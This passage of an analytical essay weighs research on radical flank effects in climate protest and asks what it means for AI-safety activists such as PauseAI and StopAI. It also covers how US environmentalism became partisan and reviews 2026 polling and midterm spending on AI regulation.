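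The evidence on tactics is mixed. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found many positive flank effects, but they thought negative ones were more likely when radicals use violence. Yet the invented activists who threw stones at cars made their moderate counterparts more popular. The evidence on targets is also mixed. According to *Disrupting the “wrong” target?*, activists lose support when they disrupt people who seem not to deserve it. Nylund and colleagues expected the same, but their participants reacted no differently to blockades of a fossil fuel company and a shop.

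The audience probably matters more. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment on a British campaign for sustainable university catering and another on American opposition to fracking. Moderates benefited from a radical flank in the British experiment. In the American one, the radicals lost support, and people who sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly.

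*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. It tracked attitudes to Fridays for Future after coverage of Last Generation, a group whose members glued themselves to roads. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at a left-leaning outlet and fell by 5% at a right-leaning one. The coverage brought Fridays for Future no lasting gain at either outlet. Commenters are not typical readers, but the pattern suggests how one protest could produce contrast in one audience and contamination in another.

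Mayrhofer and colleagues also suspect that experiments with invented groups capture an initial annoyance that fades as people get used to real groups. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt showed British adults real news articles about disruptive protests to make the test more realistic. In the preliminary results, support for environmental policy rose, but fewer people thought of themselves as environmentalists. On balance, a positive flank effect probably exists, but it is small and short-lived, and most likely among people who already lean towards the cause.

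### Backlash in the courts

The law did far more damage to Just Stop Oil than public opinion did. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 raised the penalty for blocking a road and set a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. Ministers had introduced the bill a year before Just Stop Oil appeared, so the group did not cause it. In February 2022, 63% of the public already supported provisions against tactics such as blocking roads.

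The group bears more responsibility for the new laws and prison sentences that followed. The Public Order Act 2023 created new offences, including causing disruption by attaching oneself to people or objects, and interfering with major roads and other key infrastructure. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify their anti-protest laws, and the police used those laws mainly against it. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five activists to between four and five years in prison for helping to plan the M25 blockade covered by Social Change Lab's survey. The Court of Appeal later cut the longest sentence to four years.

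Public attitudes to punishing protesters depended on which protesters people had in mind. When Berglund and colleagues asked in 2023 about nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, only 29% favoured prison, and 39% wanted a minor punishment or none. In a 2024 survey that named Just Stop Oil, a majority welcomed the long sentences.

In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won. The Labour government had adopted a ban on new North Sea licences, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so without the protests. Prison may also have contributed to the group's decision, since dozens of members had faced jail. Dana Fisher, who studies climate activism, told Grist that repression comes when activism is "starting to resonate and work". But governments also punish protest that only annoys voters, so jail sentences are weak evidence of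 success.

This kind of backlash affects moderates even when everyone can tell them apart from the radicals. The same public order laws apply to PauseAI's marches in London and to groups that block motorways. American courts have treated StopAI more leniently so far, as Wynd Kaufmyn's short jail term suggests.

### Are AI moderates distinct enough to benefit?

None of these studies measured the effect for AI protest, so any lesson for PauseAI and StopAI is an inference from other movements. Leicht is pessimistic. He accepts that vocal activists can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He argues that AI safety organisations are little known outside a small circle of experts and probably share funders with the protest movement, so opponents can blame the whole field for any misstep by protesters. This hurts the researchers and policy advisers who have to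 negotiate with governments.

He is probably right that distinctness helps. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals. Social Change Lab also thinks the flank effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. But moderates do not have to be famous. Participants in the American experiments had never heard of either group, and the moderates still gained support because everyone read a description of both. By contrast, someone who sees a blockade of OpenAI on the news may hear nothing about a policy institute that wants transparency rules.

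The field's obscurity protects it from a negative radical flank effect as well as exposing it to one. StopAI is far less well known than Just Stop Oil, and a blockade cannot discredit anyone among people who never hear of it. Any damage to reputations would occur mainly among politicians, officials and journalists, who follow the subject more closely and so can also tell its organisations apart.

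Shared money is the strongest part of Leicht's case, because a policy institute can condemn a blockade more easily than it can disown a donor. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest funder, also campaigns for AI regulation. Leicht says that senior officials in the Trump administration watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice that they can trace to the field's major funders. He also recalls that the field's reputation suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who had funded AI safety work and was convicted of fraud.

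Britain's Conservatives tried the kind of attack that Leicht expects. In 2023 Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it opposed new drilling licences. Public support for new licences rose that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, though Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security explain this better than dislike of the protesters. By February 2025 support had fallen again, and the ban on new licences survived. This is evidence against lasting harm from being linked to the protesters, but Labour was protected by being a major party with a reputation of its own, and no AI safety organisation has that protection.

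PauseAI can reply that it already keeps its distance from more radical activists. It expelled StopAI's founders, forbids lawbreaking and condemned the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. The Austrian result suggests that this distancing is sensible, but it has not satisfied critics such as Nirit Weiss-Blatt. It also doesn't address Leicht's fear that PauseAI itself will discredit the policy institutes. He advises funders and policy organisations to distance themselves from PauseAI. But if distancing works, a protest movement is less dangerous to them than he thinks.

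PauseAI is also hard to place on a scale from moderate to radical, because it makes a radical demand but uses mild tactics. In the American experiments, a radical demand made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. This suggests that PauseAI's call for a halt would not reduce support for the policy institutes, provided its protests stay lawful. The finding also weakens the hope that calling for a halt makes transparency rules look modest.

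Demanding a pause could still reduce support for PauseAI itself. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand lowered average support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53 out of 7, while radical tactics lowered it from 3.94 to 2.99. If the public considers a pause radical, PauseAI avoids only the smaller drop by obeying the law. But the public may not consider it radical. The radical animal rights group wanted people to give up meat and every other animal product, whereas a pause on training new systems would leave people with the AI they already use.

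StopAI's blockades are closer to the tactics that produced the contrast, so in principle PauseAI could benefit from them. But Simpson and colleagues gave their moderate group a mild programme of public education, lobbying and peaceful demonstrations. They did not test whether a law-abiding group gains from a radical flank when its own demand is nearly as drastic as the flank's.

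## From Silent Spring to party politics in the United States

American environmentalists won laws with votes from both parties for almost thirty years before voters came to see the environment as a Democratic issue. Historians usually date the modern movement from *Silent Spring*, which the marine biologist Rachel Carson published in 1962. She argued that DDT and other new pesticides built up in the food chain, killed birds and fish, and could harm people. She asked for restraint in using them rather than a complete ban.

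The chemical industry attacked Rachel Carson before Silent Spring came out. Velsicol, a pesticide maker, threatened her publisher with legal action and hinted that she was serving a communist plot to cut the West's food supply. Monsanto circulated a parody about a country that gives up pesticides and loses its crops to insects. In May 1963 President Kennedy's scientific advisers largely backed Carson, and in 1972 the government banned most uses of DDT.

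On 22 April 1970, about 20 million people, or one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day, mostly at local events. Gaylord Nelson, the Democratic senator who proposed it, had recruited a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, as co-chair. Politicians of both parties wanted the participants' votes. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency that year. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 by 73 votes to 0 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 by 92 to 0.

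Jeffrey Heninger is a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In its *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, he writes that AI safety feels to him like environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, because the movement is young and most people are still unsure what to think. His 2024 report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, traced how environmentalists lost Republican support, and he wants AI activists to avoid losing support in the same way.

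### How the environment became a Democratic issue

In 1990 more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans told the General Social Survey, a long-running academic poll, that the country spent too little on the environment. Over the next twenty years Democratic support barely changed, while Republican support fell steeply. In 1997 Gallup found a gap of 15 percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought global warming would seriously threaten their way of life. By 2021 the gap was more than 50 points.

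Heninger argues that the general rise in American partisanship cannot explain the whole change. When Gallup compared 24 issues in 2023, the choice between environmental protection and energy development tied with government health care for the widest partisan gap. In 2021 the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived for the sake of the climate. Left and right differed almost twice as much in the United States as in any other country surveyed. In seven countries, including France and South Korea, they did not differ significantly, even though politics in those two countries is about as partisan overall as in the United States.

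One reader objected that much of this evidence concerns climate change rather than the environment in general. Heninger replied with older Gallup data in which concern about the environment also split along party lines, though the gap was twice as large when Gallup asked about global warming.

Heninger blames the partisan split on particular choices, starting with the environmentalists' choice of allies, rather than on the Republican belief in small government. Ronald Reagan's administration had helped create the UN's climate science panel and backed the Montreal Protocol, which the Senate ratified unanimously. In the early 1980s Al Gore, then a young Democratic congressman, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Scientists and environmental groups worked closely with him and did not seriously look for a Republican of similar promise. In 1992 the Sierra Club and other groups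 that had mostly stayed out of party contests endorsed Bill Clinton, with Gore as his running mate.

In 1993 Clinton's administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). The tax exempted wind and solar power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit almost no carbon dioxide either. Each industry that won an exemption encouraged others to ask for one, and Clinton settled for a small rise in the petrol tax. The next year Republicans campaigned against the BTU tax and won the House of Representatives for the first time in 40 years, though anger over gun control also helped them.

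The other defeat was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the emissions of rich countries but not of developing ones. The Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty of that kind. The administration signed it anyway and never asked the Senate to ratify it. Pollsters who surveyed the public before and after the campaign for the treaty found no change in overall support, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

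Meanwhile the fossil fuel industry made its own alliance. In 1989 energy and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and donations to politicians. Conservative think tanks took the industry's money and promoted scientists who doubted global warming. Heninger stresses that this happened late. Until about 1996 only one major conservative think tank regularly published such material, and most had no public position on climate change, so he thinks environmentalists could still have won some of them over.

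### What partisanship cost

Heninger finds no sign that the fight won new supporters or helped Democrats to pass laws, either of which might have made losing Republicans worthwhile. Overall support for environmental spending fell, and support in Gallup's questions on global warming stayed roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. He counted major environmental laws since 1945 and found that Congress passed most of them between the 1960s and the 1980s. The Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001. Since then, Democratic presidents have joined international climate agreements and Republican presidents have left them.

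The count of laws is weaker evidence than the polls. By 1990 Congress had already built the basic framework of environmental law, so it had less left to pass. A single party can also pass a very large law, as Democrats did in 2022 when they passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the biggest climate spending law in American history, without one Republican vote. Three years later Republicans cut short many of its tax credits, which is the instability that Heninger describes. The solar farms that companies built before then are still running. But if one president imposed a pause on AI and the next lifted it, little would remain except whatever safety research people had finished during the pause.

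Heninger mainly advises activists to make allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think-tank analysts, and to keep trying after the parties have begun to divide. He tells them not to propose badly designed laws, because a defeat gives opponents something to rally against. He also warns against mission creep, in which a movement gradually adds goals to its original ones. Environmental groups now take liberal positions on many other subjects, which shrinks their pool of possible supporters, because fewer people agree with them on the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than on the environment alone. He thinks local campaigns are safer because voters often don't know what their party's position would be on a particular dam or power station.

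### How much could activists have changed?

Heninger admits that it is risky to learn too much from one movement, and he thinks fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more blame than environmentalists. He focuses on the environmentalists' choices because other activists can control similar choices. This is sensible for advice, but it can make those choices look more decisive than they were.

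His comparison between countries suggests that industry mattered a great deal. Of the seven countries where left and right did not differ, only Britain has been a large producer of oil and gas. Pew did find a difference in Canada and Australia, which export a lot of fossil fuel. Sorting explains some of the rest, since many Republicans who cared about the environment in 1990 have since died, changed their minds or left the party.

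Environmentalists sometimes worked with Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund helped George H. W. Bush's administration design the market in pollution permits that Congress created in 1990 to reduce acid rain. In 2008 Gore's campaign group broadcast an advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, who had led the Republicans to victory in 1994, appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and called for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in years. By then Republicans had more to lose than to gain from working with environmentalists. Heninger is probably right that activists should court both parties, but this works far better before the parties have divided over an issue.

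Another critic doubts that polarisation did much harm to climate policy. The critic argues that most countries broadly agree about climate change and struggle mainly with implementation, so American party politics cannot explain a worldwide problem. Someone replied that climate change had turned out easier to solve than people feared, without much government intervention. An AI problem with no cheap technical solution would depend more on governments, so polarisation would do more damage.

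That reply is convincing when applied to a pause. Clean energy can spread because it is cheap, but companies will not halt profitable research unless governments make them. The leading AI companies are also mostly American, while the United States produces only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide. A formal treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

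### Mission creep and the coalitions of 2026

PauseAI US tries to stay bipartisan by sticking to one demand and accepting almost any motive for supporting it. Felix de Simone told Transformer that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for many different reasons, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. PauseAI has also joined alliances that cross party lines. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America.

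Leicht doubts that a popular movement can stay focused in this way. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing focus, because everyone can count the deaths. AI activists have no such measure, because nobody can watch the risk of extinction rise or fall. This is another reason he expects them to shift from extinction to issues such as inequality, where the demands are simpler. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for AI regulation with laws that do nothing about dangerous systems. He would prefer several narrow organisations, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

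Irreplaceable is a test of this prediction, although it began from the other side. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded it in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). On 20 October it led a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, some with signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

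So far the coalition has kept extinction on its agenda. Irreplaceable asks for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and by "a slowdown" it means preventing AI systems that could threaten humanity's existence. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI on the danger. But the hard bargaining has not begun. In *Our Plan*, Irreplaceable aims to press a new president and Congress in 2029 and to have binding rules by 2030, which would be too late for campaigners who expect a catastrophe within three years.

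The choice of partners goes against Heninger's advice. The partners include the Women's March, National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, and none is recognisably conservative. The only politicians quoted on the walkout's page are Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, and Bernie Sanders. In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Irreplaceable also collects donations through ActBlue, a platform that serves Democratic candidates and progressive causes.

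The Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group best known for promoting the Green New Deal, is more openly on the left. It helped to organise the August occupation of OpenAI's Washington office after holding a training session with the anti-AI group QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. Common Dreams (2026) quotes a student who feared for jobs, drinking water and fair elections. Sunrise's director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, said technology billionaires were "sending us careening into fascism". Neither mentioned extinction. Wilkins thinks AI has become an "omni-cause" for Americans across the political spectrum, but a Republican who saw this protest could easily conclude that opposing AI companies was a left-wing cause.

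Irreplaceable's supporters can reasonably answer that unions and progressive groups have members, organisers and experience that AI safety groups lack, and that they might not join if asked to set aside their other causes. Heninger also wants AI activists to build broad support, but his advice would be to find conservative partners as well. There is evidence that such partners exist. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Leicht gives much of the credit to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and says PauseAI's contribution was tiny compared with theirs. He thinks the campaign worked because senators believed that the opposition was genuine.

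### Money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry has courted both parties more carefully than the protesters have. Its Leading the Future network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife, Anna. But Brockman also gave $25 million to a fund that supports Trump, Common Dreams reports.

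The industry's side spent less than its opponents, despite predictions that Leading the Future would spend $200 million. Gage counts $27.9 million from pro-industry funds up to 6 November, compared with $44.4 million from funds that favour AI safety or campaign against the big AI companies. These figures cover only independent campaign spending, not lobbying, which the companies can also use to influence policy.

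Two of the anti-industry funds opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Technology workers and unions launched one of these funds, the Guardrails Alliance, with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). These losses prove little, because campaign funds can choose opponents who already look weak. More impressively, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, which fits Heninger's view that local issues cut across party lines.

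National campaigning is becoming more partisan. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reported in October that a group called Guardrails Action had threatened candidates with "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A month earlier, Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, described a wave of social media posts claiming that warnings about AI were a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist ends. Johnston, a critic of the industry, says that its insiders are spreading the claim, much as fossil fuel companies once paid think tanks to recast the climate debate. He concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings. The claim will be easier to believe if the protesters all come from one side of politics.

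### What Democrats and Republicans think of AI

Voters are less divided than the activists. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support for more regulation, up six points from December 2025. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 people in a September AP-NORC poll held that view. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026.

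| Opinion | Democrats (YouGov: liberals) | Republicans (YouGov: conservatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Want more AI regulation, October 2026 (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% |
| Think AI is developing too fast, September 2026 (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Worry about AI ending humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| Worry about AI ending humanity, 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |

The gaps on AI in 2026 range from 13 to 22 points, close to the 15 points that Gallup found on global warming in 1997 and far below the 50 points of 2021. The questions differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but AI now looks more like climate change in 1997 than like environmentalism in the 1960s. The environmental gap opened because environmentalists lost Republican supporters, whereas the gap on AI opened because worry about extinction grew among liberals and stayed level among conservatives. The August focus groups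 on the Hugging Face break-in suggest that conservatives can still change their minds.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 42% to 29%. Two weeks earlier, Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) had reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were almost level, and 39% of people trusted neither. The public may also prefer something milder than what PauseAI or StopAI wants, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

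Fear of China is the most likely cause of a wider split between the parties. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. It also reports that Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with other countries over AI, while Democrats care more about its environmental harm. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were still split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

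PauseAI can answer that it wants an international halt, which would bind China too. It will need to make that answer heard, because in 1997 every senator who voted, Democrat or Republican, rejected a climate treaty that would have bound the United States but not China.
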